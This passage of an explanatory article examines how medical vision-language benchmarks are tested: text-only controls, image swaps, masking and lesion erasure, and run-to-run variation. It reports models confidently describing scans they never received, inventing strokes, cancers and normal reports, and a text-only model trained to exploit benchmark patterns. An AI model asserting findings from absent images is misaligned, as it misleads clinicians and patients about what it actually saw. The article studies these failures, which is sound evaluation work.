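With five options, the penalty for a wrong answer is a quarter of a point. GPT-5's 66 right and 109 wrong answers would score about 39, assuming it never declined, and GPT-4o's 6 right and roughly 24 wrong would score about zero. GPT-5 still comes out ahead because it found clues in the text. With a full-point penalty, which RadLE 2.0 applies to high-confidence wrong answers, GPT-5 would score −43 and GPT-4o about −18.

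The best rule depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester who wants to measure how much the question text reveals about the answer should require the model to answer, since a refusal hides what it could have worked out. If the aim is to find out how the model would behave when an image is missing, the tester should let it decline to answer, and should report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

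### Descriptions of images that no one sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) studied what models do when they receive no image and don't notice that it is missing. They call an answer a mirage if it describes an image the user never supplied and expresses no doubt. They distinguish this from the more familiar kind of hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a real input.

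They wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them without the image to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. One was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" On average, every model answered with a mirage more than 60 per cent of the time. When they added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90 and 100 per cent.

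The invented findings were sometimes detailed. When asked to check an MRI scan for signs of a stroke, Gemini 3 Pro reported a large bright area on the left side of the brain and named the artery that supplies that area. GPT-5 wrote a complete report on a chest X-ray and found nothing wrong. When asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

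The group used GPT-5 to classify the responses, counting each one as a mirage unless it contained a statement that the image was missing or signs of uncertainty. This would include short, confident answers that didn't describe an image, so the rate may be somewhat too high under the group's own definition. Models acknowledged the missing image more often in their ordinary chat interfaces than through the API, although adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed most of that difference.

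To see which diseases models invent, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of non-existent image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but the model named a disease much more often, including heart attacks and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The researchers told the model that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, and both details encourage it to name a disease. The result is a reasonable guide to what could happen if a hospital's software failed to attach an image but still told the model it was there, and a weaker guide to what happens when a patient forgets to attach a photograph.

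Mirages also give readers less reason to trust a model's rationale. Physicians who graded GPT-4V's image descriptions on the NEJM quiz could compare each one with the picture. A reader who sees only the text can't make that comparison, and Asadi and colleagues found that descriptions of absent images looked no different from descriptions of real ones.

### The mirage score and its floor

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images or videos. Three of the benchmarks were medical or biological: VQA-RAD, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images. They left the prompts unchanged, so the models still read that they should answer from the image provided. The mirage score is the share of its accuracy that a model keeps:

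mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

A model that scores 80 per cent with the images and 60 per cent without them has a mirage score of 75 per cent. Averaged over the benchmarks, the four models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without the images. The averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

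The formula makes no allowance for guessing. The group's version of VQA-RAD consists of 430 yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model gets 70 per cent of them right with the images and tosses a coin without them. Its mirage score is 50/70, or 71 per cent, although it has learned nothing from the text. Subtracting the chance level from both scores would solve this:

corrected score = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

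With this correction, the coin-tossing model scores zero. The correction matters less for MedXpertQA-MM, whose questions have five options, but still lowers its scores noticeably. The table uses the numbers of correct answers that Asadi and colleagues report for three of their models.

| MedXpertQA-MM, per cent | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
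| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |

Even after the correction, more than half of the advantage over guessing came from the text for two of the three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro without images did slightly better than the medical students and trainees in Zuo and colleagues' comparison. GPT-5.1 without images did slightly better than GPT-4o with them, so part of the progress on this benchmark since GPT-4o could have come from better use of the text.

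Gemini 3 Pro is the exception, gaining 40 points from the images, more than it scored without them. Its gain on MicroVQA also exceeded its text-only score. These results contradict a statement in *Mirage* that text-only accuracy exceeded the gain from images for every model and benchmark tested. The counts may come from a separate run. Gemini 3 Pro may also have declined to answer more often than the other models when it had no image, which would lower its mirage score, just as declining lowered GPT-4o's score on the 175 NEJM questions.

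The wording of the control can also change its result. To find questions that can be answered without the image, test designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with not mentioning that the image was missing. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when it was told to guess, so the usual control probably underestimates how much the text contributes.

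They suggest that a model has two ways of working, and that it picks up hidden patterns only when it behaves as if an image were present. They call this interpretation inferential. The guessing prompt also told GPT-5.1 to write down its reason, so it differed from the other prompt in two respects. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's text-only accuracy, which supports the idea of hidden patterns more directly. A dataset's name contains no medical information, so it can help only if the model has learned something about that dataset, either patterns in its questions or the questions themselves.

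### A text-only model that beat the radiologists

Asadi and colleagues trained a model to exploit such patterns, to see how well it could score without images. They used ReXVQA, a benchmark with about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays from four American health systems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot accept images, on 100,000 of the public questions and answers. On a private test set, it outscored every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10 per cent.

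The small model was released about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have been trained on the questions before the group's own training. It also generated explanations that resembled the human-written ones and described X-rays it could not see.

The comparison with radiologists is less alarming than it sounds, because the radiologists had not studied 100,000 earlier questions from the same source. As far as anyone knows, neither had the multimodal models. If the right option tends to be a little longer, or a certain phrase usually goes with "no", a program can learn these patterns from that many examples, while a doctor would never notice them. The result is stronger evidence against the benchmark than against the other models. A high test score from a specialised model trained on ReXVQA's public questions does not show that the model can read an X-ray.

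*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why training can have this effect on any model. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is small when the model assigns a high probability to the right answer. Let *L*(text) be the lowest loss possible for a model that ignores the images, and *L*(image) the lowest for a model that uses them. Then

L(text) − L(image) = β

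where β depends only on the training data. If β is close to zero, a model can ignore every image and still be almost as good as possible by the standard that training applies. Suppose the question alone lets a model give the right answer a probability of 0.90, and the image would raise this to 0.95. With the usual logarithmic loss, using the image reduces the loss from 0.105 to 0.051. A text-only model that started at 0.25, the probability of a blind guess among four options, would already have brought it down from 1.386.

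The argument also applies to mirages. Training data do not include questions whose image is missing, so nothing in training penalises a model for inventing the image. People mostly collect noteworthy pictures, which would explain why the invented ones so often show disease.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports that the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points depending on the domain, so an average over the ten domains would describe none of them. It also reports that at least one of five models was right without the image on 46 per cent of questions. That figure is harder to interpret, because five models guessing independently among five options would get at least one right answer on 67 per cent of questions.

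### Deleting the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean, which removes the compromised questions from an existing benchmark:

1. Every model in the comparison answers the whole benchmark without images.
2. The tester deletes each question that at least one of them got right.
3. The models answer the remaining questions with the images.

The group skipped an optional step that trains a text-only model to find more questions to delete, and applied the basic procedure to MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. MMMU-Pro contains academic questions from 30 subjects, and its makers had already tried to remove the ones that text-only models could solve.

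| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before | 1,042 | 2,000 | 1,730 |
| Questions after | 240 | 514 | 428 |
| GPT-5.1, per cent before and after | 61.5 → 15.4 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 → 22.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 → 23.2 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell below 20 per cent, the chance level for five options. The filter affects the score in ways that have little to do with vision, so the score alone doesn't show that the model got nothing from the microscope images.

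One problem is that lucky guesses delete questions too. Imagine a perfect benchmark on which no one can answer anything without the image. If *n* models guess independently among *k* options, the share of questions they all get wrong is

share kept = (1 − 1/k)ⁿ

With three models and five options, the chance that every model guesses wrong is 0.8³, or 51 per cent. B-Clean would delete almost half of a benchmark that had no faults. With ten models it would delete 89 per cent. On MicroVQA, it deleted 77 per cent with three models, so the text must have given away many answers, but far fewer than the number of deleted questions suggests.

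Deleting questions at random makes a score less precise but doesn't bias it. The larger problem is that B-Clean also favours questions whose text misleads. If the wording points firmly towards a wrong answer, every model will choose that answer without the image, and the question stays. An invented benchmark of 1,000 five-option questions illustrates this effect, using three models that respond alike to clues in the text and guess independently when there are none.

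| What the text does | Questions before | Questions after |
|---|---|---|
| Points to the right answer | 400 | 0 |
| Gives no help | 400 | 205 |
| Points to a wrong answer | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 405 |

Misleading questions made up a fifth of the original set and make up almost half of the filtered one. Suppose a model uses the image to rule out three of the five options and the text to choose between the other two, a sensible approach that doctors also use. If the question is misleading and the tempting answer is one of those two, the model gets no credit for ruling out the other three.

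The chance level changes for a similar reason. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero on the filtered set, because the filter kept only questions it had got wrong. These models' answers vary between attempts, so the expected score without using the images is somewhere between 0 and 20 per cent. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent, or 37 right answers out of 240, which may be above that level. A random guesser would also score that low about one time in twenty.

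GPT-5.1 answered 641 questions correctly with images on the full MicroVQA set. Only 37 of those were in the filtered set, so the filter removed the other 604. Without images, the model had answered only 456 questions correctly, so it got at least 148 of the 604 right with the image and wrong without it. The filter removed those questions because another model had guessed them. If the scores come from the same run, the filter removed at least four-fifths of the questions that GPT-5.1 got right only with the image.

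Of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, 392 test perception. The rest require the model to form a hypothesis or propose an experiment, so a low score on them could come from weak scientific reasoning.

Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered scores are not absolute measures, that they depend on which models took part, and that they are useful only for comparing those models. They report that the ranking changed after filtering on two of the three benchmarks, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapping places on both. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 went from 0.4 points behind to 2 points ahead, about ten questions out of 514. On MMMU-Pro, it went from 8 points ahead to 1 point behind, about five questions out of 428. Both new gaps are too small to show which model is better, so even the comparison between models remains uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro was the best model on every benchmark before and after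 filtering.

It would be more informative to keep all the questions and report each model's scores with and without the images, along with its refusals. The group also recommends measuring the difference between those scores. This method does not depend on which other models were tested, and it keeps the 148 questions that B-Clean would remove.

### What the text may fairly contribute

Radiologists and pathologists also use written information, as Buckley and colleagues note, and a test without any history would leave out part of their job. On this view, it is legitimate for a model to get the right answer from a good history. The Japanese exam is a reasonable test of whether a candidate can manage a patient, and GPT-4V's 68 per cent is a fair result for that purpose. The mistake is to treat the score as a measure of image reading. It is nearly worthless as one, because the model did just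 as well without the images.

Asadi and colleagues argue that current benchmarks often can't distinguish reading an image from guessing well, not that models never use images or that every high score is invalid. A mirage score of 75 per cent does not mean that a model ignored three-quarters of the images, because it may have looked at an image even when it could have answered from the text, as a doctor might confirm a diagnosis that the history had already made likely. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes the same point about single answers, where the output alone does not show whether the model used the image it was given. The paper therefore compares each answer with the one the model gives without the image, and treats the result only as a proxy.

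These studies tested models that their developers have since replaced, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025. Newer models may notice missing images more often. They may also read real images better, as Gemini 3 Pro's large gain on MedXpertQA-MM suggests. The findings about the benchmarks are less likely to be out of date, because the questions have not changed and a model with more medical knowledge should be able to answer more of them from the text. Running Gemini 3.7 Flash, the highest scorer in Mercor's MedXpertQA-MM results, without the images would show how much of its score depends on them.

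## Swapping and masking the radiograph

Taking the image away shows how well a model can answer from the text, but not what the model relied on when it had the image. In one case from *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), five models, including GPT-5, correctly diagnosed gas-filled cysts in the wall of the colon. Four of them gave the same diagnosis without the image. Those four may have used the image when they had it, or they may have guessed both times.

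A drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret because it depends on the model's default answer without a radiograph. Suppose a model answers "no" whenever the picture is not a radiograph. Without the radiographs, it will score 20 per cent on a test where the right answer is "yes" for 80 per cent of the questions, but 80 per cent on a test where the right answer is "yes" for only 20 per cent.

A more direct test is to keep the question and change the image. If a tester replaces a radiograph that shows fluid around the lungs with one that doesn't, the right answer changes, and a model that reads the image should change its answer too.

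### One question, several images

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, using 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Of these, 1,852 ask whether a finding such as pneumonia is present. For 452 of them, radiologists had drawn a box around the finding, so the right answer is always yes. The other 1,400 are more evenly split, with 50 radiographs showing and 50 not showing each of 13 findings, plus 100 normal radiographs. The remaining 696 questions quote a sentence from a report, usually with an error inserted, and ask whether it describes the radiograph accurately.

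The group tested eight systems, all with weights that anyone can download. Five were multimodal models. Two were language models that received only the question, as controls. The last, RAD-DINO with a simple classifier for each finding, received only the image.

The question stayed the same while the researchers replaced the original radiograph with one of these:

- another patient's radiograph with the same label for the finding
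- another patient's radiograph with the opposite label
- the original with a black rectangle over the marked finding, or over an area of equal size elsewhere
- no image, random noise or a photograph of a cat

Replacing the radiograph with noise or an image of a cat confirmed the problem with default answers. Three multimodal models (Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B) either declined questions about findings or answered no. Their accuracy on the questions they answered was therefore the share for which no was correct. Gemma declined most of the cat questions, usually with the words "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

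### Two rates and the difference between them

For questions about findings, Lotfinia and colleagues calculated two rates from the answers a system got right with the original radiograph. The keep rate is the share of these answers that stay the same after a swap to a radiograph with the same label. The flip rate is the share that change after a swap to a radiograph with the opposite label.

A high flip rate alone is not enough, because an erratic model may change its answer whenever the picture changes. The group therefore subtracted the changes that occurred when the label stayed the same:

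swap difference = flip rate − (100 − keep rate)

MedGemma-1.5-4B answered 1,249 of these questions correctly. It kept 76.1 per cent of those answers under the same-label swap and changed 53.5 per cent under the opposite-label swap:

53.5 − (100 − 76.1) = 29.6

A model that always answers yes has a keep rate of 100 and a flip rate of 0, so its difference is 0 − (100 − 100) = 0. Tossing a coin also gives 50 − (100 − 50) = 0. A perfect reader has a difference of 100.

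The average of the two rates is the model's accuracy on the replacement radiographs, which is 64.8 per cent for MedGemma-1.5-4B. Each question has only two possible answers, so a flipped answer is correct when the replacement has the opposite label, and a kept answer is correct when it has the same label. Every question has one replacement with the finding and one without, so answering according to how common each finding is gives no advantage.

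| Per cent | Accuracy, all questions | Keep rate | Flip rate | Swap difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, text only | 40.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
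| RAD-DINO, image only | 72.2 | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |

RAD-DINO's accuracy covers only the 1,852 questions about findings. Gemma's swap difference excludes questions that Gemma declined to answer under either swap, so it is slightly lower than the value the formula gives.

### What the swaps showed

LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, did not use the image and said yes whenever it gave an answer. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it was reversed, so its answers did not follow the label. The other three multimodal models and RAD-DINO used the image, but they left about half of their initially correct answers unchanged when the new radiograph made the opposite answer correct.

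The opposite-label swap measures whether answers follow the label, so it can't distinguish ignoring an image from misreading it. A model that examines every radiograph but misreads a third of them would still keep a third of its answers after the swap. RAD-DINO, which has no question text to rely on, kept 40 per cent. The results therefore don't show that the models ignored the image half the time.

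The average also hides large differences between findings. On pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), the four image users flipped between 67 and 92 per cent of their correct answers. On atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung), three of the four flipped less than 6 per cent.

Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the swaps with 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a collection from another hospital, and every system behaved as before. The same four followed the label, Mistral did not, and LLaVA-Med ignored the image.

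### How a text-only model got 92 per cent

MedGemma-27B, which received no images, scored 55.3 per cent overall, ahead of LLaVA-Med and Mistral. On the 452 questions for which every finding was present, it scored 91.8 per cent and beat Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate multimodal model in the study, because it answered yes to nearly all the questions about findings. On the 1,400 more evenly split questions, answering this way gave it a score of 46.4 per cent, lower than the 53.6 per cent it would have got by always answering no.

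The 55.3 per cent score also excludes 251 questions that the model declined to answer, all about report sentences. Counting those as errors lowers the score to 49.8 per cent, below the 52.0 per cent that always answering no would score.

On the questions that require the radiograph, the three multimodal models that used the image outperformed the text-only model by 4.6 to 10.4 points in balanced accuracy.

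### Covering the finding

Swapping the radiograph changes the whole image, so it can't show which part an answer depended on. For the 452 questions with a marked finding, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the box around it and counted how many correct answers changed. Because a black rectangle is unusual and might change an answer wherever it is, they also tested covering an equal area elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest.

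| Correct answers changed, per cent | Finding covered | Equal area covered elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3 | 2.8 |

RAD-DINO followed the label best when the radiographs were swapped but changed the fewest answers when they were masked. It works only from the image, so its low rate must mean that there was useful evidence outside the masked box, not that it ignored the image. In 176 of the 452 cases, the radiologists had marked more than one area for the same finding, and the mask covered only one of them. Two radiologists also reviewed 120 of the boxes. One judged that only 58 covered the main site of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did.

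Radiologists could also often answer with the box covered. One changed 38 per cent of their correct answers and another only 13 per cent, though the group had asked them to judge from the rest of the image. An answer that changes only when the finding is covered is good evidence that the model used that area, but an unchanged answer is weak evidence that it didn't.

### The radiologists' scores

Two radiologists also answered the questions for 200 unaltered radiographs, half of which showed the finding asked about. They scored 86 and 82 per cent, while the systems scored between 50 and 73 per cent. The systems that used the image detected findings about as often as the radiologists, but answered yes for 40 to 49 per cent of the radiographs without the finding.

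The radiologists had an advantage because they saw the images at 512 by 512 pixels, while the systems saw them at 224 by 224. At the smaller size, each pixel of the 35-centimetre radiograph in the earlier example would cover about 1.6 millimetres, which is too coarse to show a thin lung edge. Qwen detected only one of the 37 marked cases of pneumothorax. But RAD-DINO detected 24 of them from the same small files, so resolution alone can't explain Qwen's result. RAD-DINO also had an advantage, since the training data for its classifiers included more than half of the marked radiographs.

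Three radiologists scored 59, 74 and 81 per cent on another set of 80 radiographs, all of which showed the finding. LLaVA-Med scored 100 per cent because it always answered yes.

### When a swap changes more than the finding

Software extracted the labels for the swaps from radiology reports, so some are wrong. If one in ten replacement radiographs had the wrong label, a perfect reader would have keep and flip rates of 90 per cent, and a swap difference of 80 instead of 100. The radiologists' scores also measure agreement with the labels, so some of the 14 and 18 per cent of answers that counted as wrong may have been right.

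Another patient's radiograph also differs in more than the finding. Someone with fluid around the lungs is more likely to be very ill, to have tubes in the chest and to have had the X-ray taken in bed. A model's answers could therefore match the label because it is detecting the tubes rather than the fluid, and Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4V's answers tracked medical devices more consistently than diseases. Lotfinia and colleagues checked the effect of differences in view by using only the 680 questions for which both replacements had the same view as the original. The swap differences for the four models that used the images then ranged from 16 to 34 points, compared with 23 to 42 on the full set. Differences in view may therefore explain part of the effect, but not all of it.

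Using two radiographs of the same patient removes many of these differences. Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *ModaLens*, did this for nearly all of 3,199 cases, with 14 questions per case. They gave images to MedGemma-27B, which the other study had used as a text-only control. The model changed 20.9 per cent of its answers when it had only the image and the question, but only 4.3 per cent when the prompt also included the written report on the original radiograph.

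The label changed in only about a fifth of these trials, so most answers should have stayed the same. But in a run with a slightly different prompt, the model given the report changed its answer no more often when the label changed than when it didn't. This is a concern for anyone who wants a model to check reports against images, although following a radiologist's report is often sensible and these labels came from reports too. Telling the model in the prompt that the report might be wrong made no clear difference.

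### Erasing the lesion

In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) changed only the lesion, using an image-editing program to replace it with plausible tissue, a technique called inpainting. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. The study by Lotfinia and colleagues covered only chest X-rays and no closed commercial model. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues included colonoscopy, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT, and tested nine commercial models, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

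The nine models answered correctly for 83 to 89 per cent of the images with a lesion. When Gurram and colleagues erased the lesion from 219 images, the models still reported it in 41 to 62 per cent. When they sent a plain grey image instead, no model reported a finding, and all nine responded with a request for a better one. A test that only replaced the whole image would therefore have missed the problem in every model.

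Some of these answers may have been right, because erasing a lesion does not always remove every sign of it. A brain tumour, for example, can push the surrounding tissue out of place. Two specialists who did not know which images had been edited still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images. In the other 20, where they did not see it, the models reported the finding 43 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval, 32 to 56 per cent). Imperfect editing therefore explains only part of the result, but the sample is small and only one specialist judged each type of image.

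A model can also learn to pass this test without getting better at reading images. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model on edited images, after which it still reported only 9.6 per cent of the erased lesions. But on unedited pairs of frames from the same colonoscopy videos, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than before the training.

Editing can also add a finding. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray while preserving the patient's anatomy. Radiologists judged the results realistic 93 per cent of the time. A tester could use it to replace a normal radiograph with an abnormal version of the same image.

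Choosing replacements automatically is riskier. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) paired each image with the most similar one that had a different answer in the dataset. But the two answers could belong to different questions. If the original image's answer is "yes" to a question about fluid and the replacement's is "no" to a question about an enlarged heart, the replacement may also show fluid, and a model that still answers "yes" to the fluid question would be right.

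### Testing a single case

Someone with one interesting scan and a chat window can use the same method. Gurram and colleagues show four versions of a brain MRI case, each with the same question. The table compares the right answers with those of two invented models whose answers don't depend on finding the lesion.

| Image | Right answer | Model that always answers yes | Model that answers no to any edited image |
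|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the lesion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lesion erased | No | Yes | No |
| Same edit elsewhere, lesion intact | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unedited image without a lesion | No | Yes | Yes |

Both invented models get two of the four right. The question should name the finding, because the answer to "Is anything abnormal?" may still be yes after the lesion is erased. A specialist should check the edited image first. Each version needs a new chat and several attempts.

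The tester should compare the answers rather than the wording. When Zafar and colleagues scrambled the images, one model gave the same answer 52 per cent of the time but repeated its exact text only 0.3 per cent. Comparing only the text would have made the model seem extremely sensitive to the image.

Erasing does not suit every finding. Filling in the dark area beside a collapsed lung, for example, may not make the lung look normal. For the 24-year-old with a pneumothorax described earlier, a radiograph taken after the lung had re-expanded would be a better comparison.

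If a case counts as passed only when all four answers are right, a model that guesses yes or no at random will pass one case in 16 on average. It would pass three or more of ten cases only about 2 per cent of the time. A tester can therefore use few enough cases to read every answer closely, as Wu and colleagues did, and still compare the score with chance. The four answers also help to explain a failure. Four yeses suggest that the model answers yes by default, while a no to both edited images suggests that it reacted to the editing.

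## Repeating a test after the model or the test set has changed

The four-image test needs several attempts at each image, but GPT-4V is no longer available. On 6 June 2024, OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw both developer versions, gpt-4-vision-preview and gpt-4-1106-vision-preview. It closed them to new users on 17 June and to everyone else on 6 December. OpenAI recommended GPT-4o as the replacement, but a tester who switches to it is measuring a different model.

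OpenAI is also retiring later models. On 11 December 2026 it will shut down GPT-5 and o3, which Datta and colleagues tested on RadLE. Developers will have had GPT-5 for 16 months. It will shut down the last versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027 and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. Anyone who keeps the files can rerun models with downloadable weights, such as those Lotfinia and colleagues tested with swapped radiographs.

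### What others can still check

Wu and colleagues, Jin and colleagues and many other early testers used the ChatGPT website, where they could not select a dated version of GPT-4V. OpenAI could change the model, its safeguards or the hidden instructions that the website adds to each question, and the testers would have seen only different answers.

Researchers can still regrade GPT-4V's old answers. Wu and colleagues printed the replies and put the images online, and Jin and colleagues posted their physicians' gradings. A radiologist who doubts a red or green mark can check it against the image. But no one can now find out how often GPT-4V would have given the same reply. For example, it once wrote "no acute findings" about an extensive brain bleed, and that could have been its usual answer or a rare one.

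Jin and colleagues also tested questions 1–100 in October 2023 and 101–207 in March 2024, then combined the results into one score. GPT-4V's accuracy apparently fell from 88 per cent on the first batch to 76 per cent on the second, while the physicians' barely changed. If the batches were equally difficult and the model had not changed, a drop this large would occur only 2 or 3 per cent of the time. The model may have changed, or the new questions may have been harder for GPT-4V but not for the physicians. Repeating the first 100 questions in March 2024 would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

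Paying for developer access did not always prevent such a change. According to *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*, Microsoft planned to start automatically upgrading customers from the preview version of GPT-4 with vision to a version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It warned that the upgrade would break software that relied on certain preview features, including text recognition. A study running on the upgrade date could have used two models without the researchers noticing.

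### Different answers from the same model

Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question, because it assigns a probability to each possible next token and then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. But OpenAI's API did not allow a temperature of zero for reasoning models such as GPT-5, so Asadi and colleagues ran their models at 1.

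In *A Novel Approach to Ovarian Cancer Diagnosis via CT Imaging*, researchers gave GPT-4o the same CT cases twice and asked whether each tumour was benign or malignant. It gave the same diagnosis both times for 45 patients, or 90 per cent, which implies that there were 50 in all. It called 18 of the 45 benign and 27 malignant. Two rounds of guessing with the same proportions would agree about 51 per cent of the time, so Cohen's kappa is

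κ ≈ (0.90 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.80

That is good agreement, but it does not measure accuracy, since a model can make the same mistake twice. The descriptions of the tumours were less stable than the diagnoses, with agreement between rounds averaging 80 per cent for density and 72 per cent for the walls of the cysts. The model could therefore repeat a diagnosis but give different reasons for it.

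*Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians* reports five runs of GPT-4o on a set of clinical case questions, some with images. The model was right all five times on 86.2 per cent of cases and at least once on 90.3 per cent. Any single run must have scored between those two figures, so the total score could vary between runs by about four points at most. For o1, the corresponding figures were 90.7 and 95.6 per cent.

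Reasoning at length can make a model's answers less consistent. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) compared answers to closed questions about medical images over three rounds, with the temperature at 0.8. Thinking mode lowered consistency by 8.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash but by only 0.84 per cent for Seed1.5-VL.

Repeated runs reduce random variation, but they do not add patients. Datta and colleagues ran 50 cases three times and obtained 150 answers from each model. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures how alike the scores for the same case are across runs, was 0.64 for GPT-5. With *n* cases and *r* runs, the equivalent number of independent answers is roughly

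n × r / [1 + (r − 1) × ICC] = 150 / (1 + 2 × 0.64) ≈ 66

Two more runs of the whole exam were thus worth about 16 extra cases.

A tester who switches from a chat website to the API needs to separate the effect of the switch from this random variation. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) describes a suitable design for health questions put to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. The researchers ask each question three times through each route and compare the lists of items in the replies, using the Jaccard overlap:

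overlap = items in both replies / items in either reply

If one reply lists pneumothorax, pneumonia and asthma, and another lists pneumothorax, pneumonia and a broken rib, they share two of the four different diagnoses, so the overlap is 0.5. The researchers average the overlap between replies from the same route, then between replies from different routes. If the second average is clearly lower than the first, the route has changed the answers.

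Safeguards can change how a test is run as well as the replies. Wu and colleagues normally asked whether a target was present before asking for its coordinates. For abnormalities, they skipped the first question because it sometimes triggered a refusal that carried over to the second. They also left GPT-4V's routine disclaimers out of the printed replies, so readers can't count how often the replies included a warning to see a doctor.

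### What better prompts changed

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Medical Task Performance in GPT-4V*, looked for the prompts that made the model perform best. They ran most prompts three times, in a new chat each time, and paid attention to how the answers varied, which few other groups did at the time. When asked the same question three times about a red dot on the liver in a CT slice, GPT-4V called it the liver once and the spleen twice. It gave three different answers for a green dot on the left kidney: the aorta, the stomach and the gallbladder.

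Their hardest task was to match a medical image to one of three masks, which are silhouettes of a polyp or an organ. They compared asking a plain question with giving the model a series of steps, such as locating the polyp in the image, locating it in each mask and then choosing a mask. The table shows the number of right answers among the replies they print, including one hedged answer about the polyp when the steps were given in a single message.

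| Right answers out of three | Plain question | Steps in one message | Steps in separate messages | Separate messages, goal stated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyp in a colonoscopy image | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Liver in a CT slice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Liver in an MRI slice | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that separate messages worked best, but the replies support this only for the polyp. The improvement may reflect a preference for the first mask rather than better matching. With the steps in separate messages, GPT-4V chose the first mask in eight of nine conversations, and that mask was correct for the polyp and the MRI slice. A model that always chose the first mask would have scored 3 on each of those images and 0 on the other. Shuffling the masks between runs would have revealed such a preference.

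In another test, GPT-4V called a head MRI normal all three times it was asked. When prompted to examine the upper left of the image, where the lesion was, it reported an abnormality all three times. As with the mammogram in Wu and colleagues' study, the prompt revealed the lesion's location, and no one asked about a healthy area for comparison.

A test with a surgical photograph is more convincing because it included a text-only control. GPT-4V three times mistook a view inside the uterus for joint surgery. When the prompt named the operation, the removal of fibroids, the model correctly identified the instrument as a wire loop in all three runs. Given the same prompt without the photograph, it answered "hysteroscope", the viewing device, every time, so it must have used the photograph and not just the operation's name to identify the loop. When the researchers added "ring-shaped" to the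 text-only prompt, however, GPT-4V did suggest the loop.

Chen and colleagues kept the ten techniques that scored highest, and techniques chosen this way tend to score better on the images used to choose them than on new ones. They also warn that updates to GPT-4V could make their advice obsolete. They date the version they used to between 27 September and 18 October 2023, though a later passage about image uploads extends the period to 12 December. Trying the same prompts on a current model would test whether the advice still works, but not whether it worked on GPT-4V.

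### How test questions get into training data

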